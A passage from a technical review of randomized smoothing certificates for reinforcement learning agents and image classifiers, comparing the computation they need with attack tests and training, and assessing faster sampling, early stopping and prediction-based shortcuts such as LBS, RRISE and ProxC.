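A robot that has to act every 40 milliseconds can't wait 2 seconds for its smoothed values. At the faster speed, it could evaluate about 200 copies in 40 milliseconds, which is enough for S-DQN but not for CROP with 10,000 copies. On this hardware, CROP with that many copies is therefore limited to simulators and to tasks that allow about 2 seconds per decision.

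### CROP's hours and days

Wu and colleagues certified every action in ten episodes of 500 steps, so they sampled at 5,000 states. This took 2 to 9 seconds per state, or roughly 17 to 75 minutes per episode and 2.5 to 12.5 hours in total. They ran the experiments on three kinds of graphics card and attribute the range in times to how busy the servers were.

Before certifying, the algorithm also has to estimate the range of the network's values, once per network. Wu and colleagues include the noisy copies at every step in this work, so each episode used for the estimate can take as long as an episode being certified. They still consider the estimate a small computation.

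The bounds on the return, computed from 10,000 noisy episodes of 500 steps each, took up to 3 hours in most cases. The tree search took from a few hours to five days. If sampling accounts for nearly all of that time, the search can cover about 48,000 to 216,000 states in five days. An ordinary 200-step episode of Freeway takes about one second at the speed above, so the search took very roughly 10,000 to 400,000 times as long as playing the game once.

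### Certificates, attack tests and training on the same hardware

Kumar and colleagues give the time per episode for their noisy runs and for their attacks, all on one type of graphics card. Multiplying these by the number of episodes gives the following totals:

| Task | Training | Certificate | Attack test, one setting | Attack test, all settings at one budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, five frames | 16 min | 22–33 min | 5–6 min | 21–23 min |
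| Pong, a single point | 11.1 h | 1.1–1.3 h | 11–17 min | 34–51 min |
| Freeway | 14.2 h | 3.8 h | 45–47 min | 2.2–2.3 h |
| Mountain Car | 38 min | 1.9–2.5 h | 1.4–3.1 h | 4.1–9.2 h |
| Pong, full game | 12.0 h | 10.6–12.9 h | 2.5–2.8 h | 15–17 h |

A certificate uses 10,000 episodes, while an attack test uses 1,000 per setting, or 250 per setting in Mountain Car. The setting is a number that controls how much harm an attack must do to justify using some of the attack budget. The best value isn't known in advance, so Kumar and colleagues tried three in most tasks, four in this version of CartPole and six in the full game of Pong, and kept the most damaging result at each budget.

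In most of these tasks, certification uses ten times as many episodes as testing one attack setting but takes only about four to seven times as long, because an attacked episode takes about twice as long as a noisy one. Testing every attack setting takes at least half as long as certification in CartPole and Freeway, and longer than certification in the full game of Pong.

In Mountain Car, testing the agent under even one attack setting can take longer than computing the certificate. An attacked episode took 20 to 44 seconds, while a noisy episode took less than one second. This agent has continuous actions, and the attack on it is set to take 100 gradient steps for each observation. The attack on the other agents searches only when some action would do enough harm, and stops as soon as it changes the agent's choice.

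When Kumar and colleagues attacked smoothed agents, they averaged over 128 noisy copies every time the attack evaluated the network or computed a gradient. In CartPole, an attack with a budget of 0.2 can use up to 40 iterations on one observation. If a backward pass is counted as another forward pass, this comes to about 10,000 forward passes for a single step, compared with one per step in a certification episode. The attack often stops early or skips a step, so its average is lower, but testing a smoothed agent thoroughly with attacks can easily take more computation than certifying it.

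Certification takes about a tenth as long as training for single-point Pong and about a quarter as long for Freeway. In CartPole and Mountain Car, where training is quick, certification takes longer than training.

An agent that fails early can be quicker to certify. In CartPole, the time per episode dropped from 0.20 seconds at the lowest noise level to 0.13 seconds at the highest, probably because the pole fell sooner. In Freeway, where every episode has 250 steps, the time hardly changed.

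### The formula takes almost no time

Nearly all the time for a return certificate goes into playing the episodes. Mu and colleagues report that ReCePS computes the bound for one budget in 0.016 seconds in CartPole, compared with 0.039 seconds for the sum over thresholds. In Freeway, both take 0.03 seconds.

They describe their method as more efficient, but it needs 1,000 extra episodes, for a total of 11,000. At the CartPole speeds of Kumar and colleagues, the extra episodes take 130 to 200 seconds. The method saves 0.023 seconds per budget, so it would take more than 5,000 budgets to make up for that time.

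*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how often an agent will perform well on new tasks with no attacker present. Its calculation is also quick, and the running time grows modestly with the number of sampled tasks. Playing fewer episodes, or playing them faster, would therefore shorten certification much more than speeding up the calculation.

### Which test is the baseline?

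How much longer certification takes depends on the test it is compared with. The experiments in *CAMP in the Odyssey* use 100 episodes for a standard test, 1,000 for each attack setting and 10,000 for each certificate. A certificate therefore needs 100 times as many episodes as the standard test and 10 times as many as one attack setting.

But in CartPole, each agent faces two attacks, PGD and a variant that adjusts its step size, at five budgets each. These ten combinations take 10,000 episodes, as many as the certificate, so the ratio is 1. If the attacked episodes take about twice as long, as they did for Kumar and colleagues, testing takes longer than certification.

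Testing a sixth budget would require 2,000 more attack episodes, but certifying it would take only another fraction of a second of arithmetic, because certification reuses the same noisy episodes for every budget.

Here is the same 10,000-episode certificate compared with tests from several studies:

| Test | Episodes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, one attack on S-DQN | 5 | 2,000 |
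| Kumar and colleagues, routine check while training in CartPole | 10 | 1,000 |
| Learned attacker on simulated robots | 50 | 200 |
| *CAMP in the Odyssey*, standard test | 100 | 100 |
| *CAMP in the Odyssey*, one attack setting | 1,000 | 10 |
| *CAMP in the Odyssey*, all attack settings for one CartPole agent | 10,000 | 1 |
| GS and colleagues, acceptance test in one configuration | 10,000 | 1 |

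These are ratios of episodes, not of total time, so they leave out the training of the learned attacker.

The highest ratios come from comparisons with the smallest tests. Five episodes may be enough to show that an attack destroys an agent's score, but not to measure a moderate loss reliably. A certificate should take about 1,000 times as long as a quick check during training. Adding a return certificate to a thorough attack test, however, at most roughly doubles the total time.

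### Waiting time and total computation

Adding machines can shorten the wall-clock time, which is how long it takes to get a certificate, without reducing the total computation across all the machines. That total determines how much electricity or rented processor time the certificate uses.

Episodes are independent, so different machines can play them at the same time. Suppose every episode of Freeway takes 1.35 seconds and each machine plays one at a time. Ignoring the time to start the machines, a 200-episode test and a 10,000-episode certificate take:

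| Machines | Test | Certificate | Ratio of waiting times | Ratio of total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 min | 3.8 h | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 1.35 s | 68 s | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1.35 s | 13.5 s | 10 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1.35 s | 1.35 s | 1 | 50 |

With up to 200 machines, testing and certification speed up equally. Adding more machines speeds up only certification, because the test has no more work to divide among them. Neither can take less time than one episode, because each step in an episode depends on the one before.

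Episodes on a physical robot can't be run in parallel unless its owner has many copies of it. If an episode lasts one minute, 200 episodes take a little over three hours, while 10,000 take about a week of continuous operation, not counting the time to reset the robot.

#### Batching

A graphics processor can do thousands of calculations at once, and evaluating a single observation uses only a small part of that capacity. Evaluating many observations in a batch therefore takes much less time than evaluating them one by one.

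In CROP, the per-action certificates for ten episodes take 50 million forward passes, while the bounds from 10,000 noisy episodes take only 5 million. Yet Wu and colleagues report that both take a similar amount of time. At 3 hours, the bounds take about 2.2 milliseconds per pass, compared with 0.2 to 0.9 milliseconds for the per-action certificates.

Per-action certification can batch all the noisy copies of an observation, but in a noisy episode the next observation doesn't exist until the agent has acted. The simulator also has to advance 5 million steps for the noisy episodes and only 5,000 for the per-action certificates. The timings don't separate these two causes, but they show that counting forward passes can be a misleading way to compare how long different methods take.

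Parallel simulators allow batching across whole episodes too. Suppose 1,000 copies of Freeway run side by side. At each step, the program collects their observations, adds separate noise to each, sends them through the network together and returns an action to each copy. For 10,000 episodes of 250 steps, this reduces the number of calls to the network from 2.5 million to 2,500, although the network still processes 2.5 million observations.

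The network would need 8 to 38 minutes for these 2.5 million passes if it processed them in batches at CROP's speed, while playing the episodes one after another takes 3.8 hours. Running the simulators would add to the 8 to 38 minutes, and could become the bottleneck if there are too few processor cores.

The same approach also speeds up standard tests, so it doesn't necessarily lower the ratio of certification time to testing time. It speeds up certification more than testing when the test is too small to fill a batch.

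Tree search is harder to split across machines. Several machines can explore different branches at once, but pruning relies on the lowest return found so far. A machine that starts early may explore a branch that a later result would have ruled out, so finishing sooner can take more total computation.

### Repeating the certificate for each noise level and agent

Each noise level needs its own episodes, because the noise changes what the agent observes and does. Comparing five noise levels therefore takes 50,000 episodes. *CAMP in the Odyssey* certifies CartPole agents at five noise levels, for three training methods and two versions of the task. These 30 certificates take 300,000 episodes, or 10 to 17 hours at the speeds of Kumar and colleagues.

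Someone who only wants the best guarantee for one agent needs far fewer episodes. They could run 100 episodes at each of the five noise levels, pick the most promising level, and certify only that one with 10,000 new episodes, for a total of 10,500. Picking a poor level would lower the guarantee but not invalidate it. Computing five certificates at 95% confidence and reporting the highest lowers the confidence below 95%, because any of the five could be too high. Dividing the permitted 5% error among the five certificates corrects this.

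If the agent trains with the same noise it will face later, each noise level also requires a new agent. For single-point Pong, training takes 11 hours per level, while the certificate takes little more than an hour.

Other changes need no new episodes. For example, Li and colleagues vary how strongly a bad episode counts against the agent. Changing this only in the evaluation means applying a different formula to the returns already recorded, although changing it in training produces a new agent, which needs its own episodes.

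Researchers who compare training methods also have to certify agents from several training runs, because the same method can produce good or bad agents depending on its random seed, the number that fixes its random choices. Sun and colleagues trained 15 Freeway agents with each method, and certifying that many would take about 56 hours per method on one machine.

Kumar and colleagues trained five Freeway agents at each noise level and kept the one that did best in validation runs. Only one agent in five then needs a certificate, but the result is weak evidence of how robust a typical agent trained with that method would be. GS and colleagues trained one agent per algorithm in each environment, with seed 0. A customer deciding whether to accept one finished agent only needs to test or certify that agent.

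## What more samples, more noise and better training buy

Running 10,000 episodes instead of 100 at best roughly doubles the certified radius. More noise can increase the radius further without adding runtime, until the agent starts to play badly. Better training can help the agent tolerate more noise, but it sometimes takes longer than the certification itself.

### Allowing for an unlucky sample

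A certificate based on m samples has to allow for the chance α that the sample was unlucky. The methods described so far use three formulas for this:

- **Hoeffding's inequality** subtracts (range) × √(ln(1/α)/2m) from an observed average.
- **The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality** subtracts √(ln(2/α)/2m) from the share of episodes that reach each threshold.
- **The Clopper–Pearson bound** works for yes-or-no outcomes. After k successes in m episodes, it is the success rate p at which the chance of k or more successes would be exactly α. If every episode succeeds, then p^m = α, so p = α^(1/m).

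Suppose a noisy agent succeeds in every one of its m episodes. The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is then the largest total budget at which it is still sure to succeed in at least half of its episodes. At 99% confidence, the three formulas give:

| Episodes (m) | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding | DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.70σ | 1.03σ | 0.98σ |
| 1,000 | 2.60σ | 1.66σ | 1.63σ |
| 10,000 | 3.31σ | 2.17σ | 2.14σ |
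| 100,000 | 3.91σ | 2.59σ | 2.57σ |

With Clopper–Pearson, the first tenfold increase in episodes adds 0.91σ to the certified radius, the next adds 0.71σ and the last adds 0.60σ. At Freeway's speed of 1.35 seconds per episode, going from 10,000 to 100,000 episodes takes another 34 hours and raises the radius by 18%.

The choice of formula matters more than the number of episodes. Clopper–Pearson gives a larger radius with 1,000 episodes than either of the other formulas gives with 100,000. When none of the m episodes fails, its upper bound on the failure rate is about ln(1/α)/m, which shrinks tenfold when m grows tenfold. The margins in the other two formulas shrink only in proportion to 1/√m.

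Clopper–Pearson applies only to yes-or-no outcomes. CROP averages action values, and Li and colleagues average a function of the return, so both methods use Hoeffding's inequality instead. Applying Clopper–Pearson separately to each of CartPole's 200 thresholds takes 2.15 times as many episodes for the same radius.

Raising the confidence level from 99% to 99.9% takes just 1.5 times as many failure-free episodes for the same radius, because the radius depends only on ln(1/α)/m.

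### When the agent sometimes fails

For an agent that sometimes fails, extra episodes help even less. These are the Clopper–Pearson radii at 99% confidence for agents that succeed in 99% and 90% of their sampled episodes:

| Episodes (m) | 99% succeed | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.52σ | 0.87σ |
| 1,000 | 2.05σ | 1.15σ |
| 10,000 | 2.24σ | 1.24σ |
| 100,000 | 2.30σ | 1.27σ |
| No limit | 2.33σ | 1.28σ |

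At a 90% success rate, running 10,000 episodes instead of 100 raises the radius by 42%. Running 100,000 adds only another 0.03σ, and the radius can't exceed 1.28σ with any number of episodes. If better training raised the success rate from 90% to 95%, the radius from 10,000 episodes would be 1.60σ.

### Choosing the noise level

At a fixed success rate, doubling σ doubles the radius without a single extra forward pass. But the success rate usually falls as the noise grows. Here is an invented agent at four noise levels, ignoring sampling error:

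| Noise level (σ) | Success without an attacker | Guaranteed success, budget 0.1 | Guaranteed success, budget 0.5 | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 98% | 3% | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 97% | 43% | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 85% | 51% | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 55% | 36% | 0.20 |

The best noise level depends on the attacker's budget. The lowest level gives the best guarantee against a budget of 0.1 but almost no guarantee against a budget of 0.5, for which σ = 0.4 is best.

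Wu and colleagues give similar advice and found the same pattern in their tree search. In Freeway, an agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method had a certified return of 3 at σ = 0.005 against a per-step budget of 0.001, but only 1 at large noise levels. The RadialRL agent had a certified return of 2 at σ = 0.75 against a budget of 1.2, but only 1 at σ = 1.

The amount of noise an agent can tolerate varies greatly between games. The most robust Freeway agents played as well at σ = 4 as without noise, while most Pong agents tolerated less than a hundredth of that. Tolerance also depends on training. In Freeway, agents with standard training did best at about σ = 0.1, and more noise made them play worse without making them more robust.

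At σ = 4, the standard deviation of the noise is four times the range from black to white, so a single noisy frame shows very little. An agent that still plays well may be relying on large features spread over many pixels, or may hardly be using the picture at all. In Freeway, for example, an agent that always moves the chicken forward still gets it across sometimes, and false observations cannot change what that agent does.

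The per-action radius can also shrink while the agent still plays well. In Freeway, RadialRL's radius peaked at 1.6 when σ was 1 and fell at higher σ, although its score did not. Wu and colleagues attribute this to two opposite effects of noise. Noise makes the average values change more slowly when the observation changes, which increases the radius. But it also mixes in observations for which another action is better, which brings the values of the two best actions closer together and reduces the radius.

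### Winning back the lost reward

An agent that has never practised with noise can lose most of its reward when someone smooths it. Sun and colleagues measured this in Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. These are average scores without an attacker, on a scale where the ordinary Q-learning agent scores 1:

| Agent | Without noise | Smoothed | Smoothed, with a trained denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 1.000 | 0.424 | 0.989 |
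| RadialRL | 0.926 | 0.310 | 0.929 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.949 | 0.345 | not tested |

Smoothing alone didn't protect the standard agent either. It scored 0 with or without smoothing when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.01. With the denoiser, it scored 0.818 under the same attack.

Part of the loss comes from the choice of σ. Sun and colleagues used 0.1 in Pong, at least three times what Wu and colleagues recommend for that game. A lower noise level would have reduced the reward less, but it would also have lowered the maximum radius.

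Sun and colleagues leave the Q-network unchanged and train only the denoiser, using two losses:

- The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between the cleaned-up observation and the original.
- The temporal difference loss compares the Q-network's value for the cleaned-up observation with the reward the agent received plus the discounted value of the best next action, calculated from a clean observation.

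If trained with only the reconstruction loss, the denoiser could restore the background of a Pong frame almost perfectly but blur the ball, because the ball covers so few pixels. The temporal difference loss penalises errors that change the estimated value of an action. The guarantee still holds with the denoiser, because the smoothing proof treats the denoiser and the Q-network as a single function.

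Agents with continuous actions tolerate noise better. In two walking tasks, smoothing lowered the score of a standard PPO agent from 0.870 to 0.783. Sun and colleagues trained a PPO agent with smoothing, so that at each step it took the median of the actions suggested for several noisy copies of its observation. It scored 0.929, higher than the standard agent without smoothing. Its lowest score across four attacks was still only 0.226, compared with 0.132 for the standard agent. Adding Zhang and colleagues' training method raised the lowest score to 0.604. Training with smoothing takes extra computation because the agent evaluates several copies at every step while it collects experience.

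### Throwing away impossible observations

Noise often produces observations that could never occur, such as a CartPole reading with the cart beyond the end of the track. If these are discarded, the remaining votes may agree more often, but *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting the new vote share into the usual formula can give a false certificate.

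Suppose a filter discards nine out of ten noisy copies of an observation, and the agent chooses "left" on 90% of the rest. Then only 9% of all copies both pass the filter and lead to "left". The smoothing proof limits how fast this 9% can change when an attacker shifts the observation, but it doesn't limit the 90%, because the shift also changes how many copies pass the filter.

Their simplest counterexample has a single input and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy values below −1, which count as votes for one label, and values above 1, which count as votes for the other. At an input of −0.1, the first label gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. That is too large, because the majority switches at 0, which is 0.1 away. Calculating the radius from each label's share of all the noisy copies, including those the filter removes, gives exactly 0.1.

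The usual formula remains valid if the set of possible observations is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two possible observations is also possible. Limits on the cart's position and the pole's angle define a convex set, but the set of Pong frames is not convex, because averaging two frames with the ball in different places gives a picture with two faint balls, which the game never produces.

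Filtering didn't help in Khilji and colleagues' experiments with images, even with a valid formula. In one experiment, a published filter discarded noisy copies when the classifier was at most 90% confident. At a radius of 0.5, a valid method certified 32.0% of the images correctly, compared with 39.2% without a filter. The invalid formula gave 60.1%. They then attacked 128 images and found 12 whose label changed within the radius given by the invalid formula.

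They also prove a result about whole episodes, for attacks that shift the robot's proposed actions. It bounds the chance of avoiding a safety violation, not the return, so it doesn't tighten the return certificates described earlier. In a simulated navigation task, it guaranteed a 56% to 66% chance of avoiding a violation when the total shift was at most 0.02. Most of the episodes without a violation ended because time ran out before the robot reached its goal.

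### Training for a larger radius

Training with noise teaches an agent to perform well despite the noise, but doesn't directly encourage a large certified radius. *CAMP in the Odyssey* adds that incentive to the training of Q-learning agents, using a method called Certified-rAdius-Maximizing Policy (CAMP).

The return certificate itself is hard to use as a training objective, since it comes from counting the results of thousands of episodes. CAMP therefore starts from a simpler radius, based on the agent's average return J when it plays with noise. If returns lie between J_min and J_max, the average stays above a target ξ for any total budget up to

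σ × [Φ⁻¹((J − J_min)/(J_max − J_min)) − Φ⁻¹((ξ − J_min)/(J_max − J_min))].

In CartPole, with returns between 0 and 200 and a target of 150, an average return of 180 gives a radius of 0.61σ, and an average of 190 gives 0.97σ. CAMP argues that an agent keeps its average high by not changing its action when the observation changes a little. This is easier when the best action's value is far above the runner-up's, according to CROP's formula for per-action radii.

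For each noisy observation, the training adds the penalty

λ × max(0, η − gap),

where the gap is the difference in value between the two best actions, η is the desired gap and λ is the weight of the penalty. If the two values are 5 and 4, η is 3 and λ is 1, the penalty is 2. CAMP sets η to the whole spread of values in the current batch of training data. Multiplying all the values by ten would widen the gap without changing any decision, but it would also raise η tenfold.

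Adding this penalty to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate its values. CAMP avoids this by training two networks. The first, a reference network, learns the values in the usual way. The second learns to choose the same actions as the first while widening the gap, and the penalty applies only where both networks rank the same action higher. Only the second network is deployed, so playing and certification take no longer than before.

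CAMP's largest improvement came in the version of CartPole where the agent sees the last five observations. At σ = 0.4, it doubled the certified return for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, compared with training with noise alone. It also did much better in a simulated motorway task, but its gains in Pong, Freeway and BankHeist were smaller. All these certificates come from ordinary policy smoothing after training, so they remain valid even if the reasoning behind the penalty is only approximate.

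The evidence that a wider gap caused the improvement is weaker. In CartPole, the smallest gap over 10,000 episodes was 0 for the other agents and at most 0.0002 for CAMP's agents. A gap that small would hardly hinder an attacker. The gap at ordinary steps would be more informative, but the study reports only the minimum.

In most tasks, training took about twice as long:

| Task | CAMP (GPU hours) | Training with noise alone (GPU hours) |
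|---|---|---|
| CartPole, one frame | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| CartPole, five frames | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Motorway | 13.78 | 7.00 |
| Pong, a single point | 27.91 | 12.73 |
| Freeway | 29.75 | 14.60 |
| BankHeist | 20.11 | 19.63 |

In the Atari games, CAMP trains for only 1 million steps more than the usual 10 million, so the doubling in Pong and Freeway is surprising. Frequent testing may explain much of it. The study ran 100 test episodes on the new network every 1,000 steps, or 100,000 episodes in total. The reported hours include this testing, so testing less often might greatly reduce CAMP's hours.

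The extra 15 hours of training on Freeway would be enough to run about 40,000 more certification episodes at the speed Kumar and colleagues measured, though they used different hardware. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, running 50,000 episodes instead of 10,000 would raise the certified radius by only about 2%. Even a modest improvement from training would raise it more. So far, CAMP works only for agents that choose from a finite list of actions.

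### Training the agent to avoid risk

An agent can also become easier to certify by giving up some average reward to avoid very bad episodes. Li and colleagues train agents to maximise

(1/β) × ln E[exp(β × return)], with β < 0.

For small β, this is roughly the average return plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β penalises variable returns more. Suppose one agent's return is always 10, while another's is 12 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The second agent has the higher average, 10.8, but with β = −0.3 it scores only 6.9, while the first scores 10.

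In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a simulated spacecraft, the certified bounds improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The bounds also rose and then fell in CartPole and in a machine repair task. This happened whether Li and colleagues certified the ordinary average return or the risk-averse score.

The repair task offers a possible reason. A machine wears out through ten levels, and a repair costs 2 before it fails and 5 afterwards. The best policy is to repair the machine when wear reaches a certain threshold, and a more cautious agent uses a lower one. Li and colleagues argue that the cautious agent is more likely to make the same decision with a wrong reading as with a correct one. A lower threshold probably also reduces the cost of mistakes, because a repair that comes one or two levels late may still come before the machine fails. If the threshold is too low, the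 agent wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

The paper describes its work as the first attempt to improve the certificates of reinforcement learning agents, but Sun and colleagues had done this in 2024, and CAMP did it in 2025. The printed algorithm also applies the exponential function at every step instead of once to the total return. If the code does the same, the risk-averse bounds are wrong.

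The budgets in Lunar Lander also extend too far, up to 1, which is 20 times the noise level (σ) of 0.05. Guaranteeing success in half of all episodes at 20σ would take more than 10⁸⁹ episodes without a failure. With any realistic sample, a valid bound at that budget would be close to the lowest possible return for every agent, so the comparison is informative only up to a budget of about 0.2. The CartPole results are more useful because a noise level of 0.2 makes it feasible to certify budgets up to about 0.7.

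## Whether the sampling can be cut without losing the guarantee

Stopping the sampling early can make certification several times faster while keeping the full guarantee. Replacing the samples with a prediction saves much more time, but the guarantee then holds only on average over inputs, or not at all. Almost all of this work concerns image classifiers.

### Stopping once the evidence is enough

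Suppose we want to show that a noisy agent still succeeds in at least half of its episodes against an attacker with a total budget of B = σ. By the smoothing formula, it is enough to show that the agent succeeds in more than 84.1% of episodes without an attacker. If it succeeds in 27 episodes out of 27, that proves this at 99% confidence, and the other 9,973 of the 10,000 episodes in a standard certificate are unnecessary for this question.

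But stopping as soon as an ordinary confidence bound looks good weakens the guarantee, as it does in the CORE-RL acceptance test. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), a study of how to certify that a model update changed only what it was meant to change, measured this in simulation. Recomputing a Clopper–Pearson bound every 5 samples gave a false certificate 33% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%.

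Sequential tests solve this by measuring evidence against a claim as the money a gambler would have after betting against it. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) gives the example of a robot that sometimes ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted. The gambler starts with 1 and bets against the claim that this error happens in at least 10% of steps. Each step without an error multiplies the money by 1.05, and each error multiplies it by 0.55.

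If the true error rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average, and at higher error rates the gambler loses on average. If the claim is true, the chance of the money ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often we look. Once it reaches 20, we can stop and reject the claim with 95% confidence. If no errors occur, this takes 62 steps. Statisticians call the money an e-value, and they call a test anytime-valid if it can be stopped at any time.

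A fixed-length test would need only 29 steps without an error. The largest allowed bet also needs 29, but it loses everything at the first error. The best stake depends on the true error rate, which nobody knows in advance, so Trakas and colleagues divide the money among several stakes and use the average. With ten stakes, the average reaches a target of 100 in at most about 50% more steps than the best of the ten would need alone.

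For the agent at the start of this section, the claim to reject is that it fails in at least 15.9% of episodes. With the best stake for each failure rate, a test at 99% confidence takes roughly this long:

| True failure rate | Average number of episodes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 35 |
| 5% | 80 |
| 10% | 320 |
| 15% | 16,000 |

The last agent is so close to the limit that the test takes longer than a standard certificate. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which applies sequential tests to language models, proves that halving the distance to the limit unavoidably requires about four times as many samples. If the failure rate is above the limit, the test will probably never stop, so the tester should set a maximum number of samples and issue no certificate if the test reaches it.

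A test like this can check only one claim about one budget. To get guarantees for every budget, as a standard return certificate allows, the tester needs a confidence sequence, a bound that holds at all sample sizes at once. A confidence sequence takes more samples than a fixed-length test. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, it needed 451 samples without an error to show that a rate was below 2% at 95% confidence, while a fixed-length test would need 149.

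On classifiers, the savings vary widely:

- Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, choose the radius in advance and sample in stages. This cut the average certification time by a factor of up to 55.
- Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, uses confidence sequences. In timings by Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, one version took 1.2 seconds per image instead of 9.8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 24.9 seconds instead of 123.5 on ImageNet. With noise-trained networks, the share of images certified correctly changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.
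- Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026), in *Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness*, report a 20-fold cut in samples compared with traditional methods. A small network looks at each image and predicts a starting point for the sequential test. A poor prediction can make the test slower but not invalid, as long as the method sets each stake before it sees the next vote.

Park and colleagues saw a much smaller saving with an early-stopping method based on Voráček's. At a strict setting, it still used 7,281 of 10,000 noisy copies on CIFAR-10. The method also stops adaptively and then computes the final radius from an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound, which can bring back the problem of repeated checks.

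### Replacing the noisy copies with a calculation

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), the method that Lin and colleagues propose, tries to work out what noise would do to the network without running the network on noisy copies:

1. Run the network once on the original image and record the features that enter its last layer.
2. Calculate how each feature responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and assume that it responds in a straight line to larger changes too. Gaussian noise on the pixels then becomes roughly Gaussian noise on the class scores.
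3. Replace this Gaussian with a similar Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of class probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 sets from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the top class has the highest probability, and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound and a radius in the usual way.

The draws in step 4 are cheap because they don't involve the network. These are the times per image, with 100,000 noisy copies for ordinary smoothing:

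| Hardware and task | Ordinary smoothing | LBS | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 graphics processor, CIFAR-10 | 9.8 s | 0.7 s | 14 |
| A100 graphics processor, ImageNet | 123.5 s | 10.8 s | 11 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s | 33 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, CIFAR-10, ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s | 267 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, CIFAR-10, SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s | 494 |

The gain is largest on the Raspberry Pi, a very small computer that can't evaluate many copies at once. It also depends on using 100,000 copies. With 1,000 copies, ordinary smoothing would take about 7 seconds on the Raspberry Pi with SqueezeNet, and LBS would be about 5 times as fast.

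LBS doesn't keep the guarantee, however. Its confidence bound covers the sampling error in drawing from the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the real network's votes. Lin and colleagues bound the error of step 3 when the noise in the class scores is small, but they don't subtract this error from the radius. They give no bound for step 2, which assumes the noise on the image is small. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28, while the largest radius they report in the comparison is 1.

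Their results also suggest that the approximation is poor. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing certified 8.4% of images with the correct label, and LBS certified 85.4%. Ordinary smoothing measures the votes very accurately with 100,000 copies, so a good approximation should have given a figure close to 8.4%. Lin and colleagues present the difference as an improvement in robustness, but it seems more likely that LBS is certifying images on which the real smoothed network fails.

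### Predicting the vote share

RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, trains a second network to predict the vote share from the original image. The training targets come from 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. The prediction q can be too high, so RRISE then calculates a correction δ from images that it didn't use in training:

1. For each of these images, compute a lower confidence bound on the true vote share by ordinary sampling.
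2. Subtract this bound from the prediction.
3. Choose δ so that, for example, about 75% of the differences are no larger than δ.

For a new image, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ). If q is 0.95 and δ is 0.05, the radius is 1.28σ after a single forward pass. The method uses conformal calibration, which limits how often future errors will exceed a given size, based on past errors.

On four image datasets, RRISE certified nearly as many images correctly as ordinary smoothing with 10,000 copies, with a largest difference of 0.84 percentage points. Both methods had a nominal 25% limit on the chance of error in the main experiments. In ordinary smoothing, this limits each image's chance of an unlucky noise sample, and a new sample can correct the error. RRISE's radius, however, could be too large for the same quarter of images every time.

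RRISE saves time only after about 50,000 to 100,000 queries, because preparing each training target takes as much sampling as one ordinary certificate. The break-even point is therefore close to the number of training images in each dataset. Compared with methods that already stop early or adapt the sample size, RRISE broke even on CIFAR-10 after about 180,000 to 210,000 queries.

### Approving inputs with one noisy pass

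*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) presents ProxC, a method that only decides whether to approve an input at a radius r chosen in advance, rather than predicting a radius. ProxC adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the input if the network's score for the chosen label is above a threshold.

To set the threshold, ProxC runs the full certificate on n calibration inputs, usually 200 to 500. It then finds the lowest threshold that satisfies

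(1 + k)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where k is the number of calibration inputs that the quick check approves but the full certificate doesn't, and α is the permitted rate of false approvals. The right-hand side is smaller than α to allow for an attacker who changes the input by up to r.

With α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7% at r = 0.14 but only 0.08% at r = 0.75. Because of the 1 in the numerator, ProxC needs at least about 1,200 calibration inputs to approve anything at the larger radius, which is why the standard version has no result there. A version that uses thousands of noisy copies of each calibration input can produce a result at that radius.

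On ImageNet at r = 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues compared two ways of using ProxC with a full certificate from 2,000 copies:

| Method | Forward passes per image | Speed-up | Images approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 2,000 | 1 | 70.1% |
| ProxC alone | 51 | 39 | 56.1% |
| ProxC first, full certificate if it rejects | 829 | 2.4 | 72.4% |

Of the 51 passes, 50 are used to choose the label and one to decide whether to approve it. The combined method's approval rate is 2.3 percentage points higher than the full certificate's because it includes images approved by ProxC but not by the full certificate.

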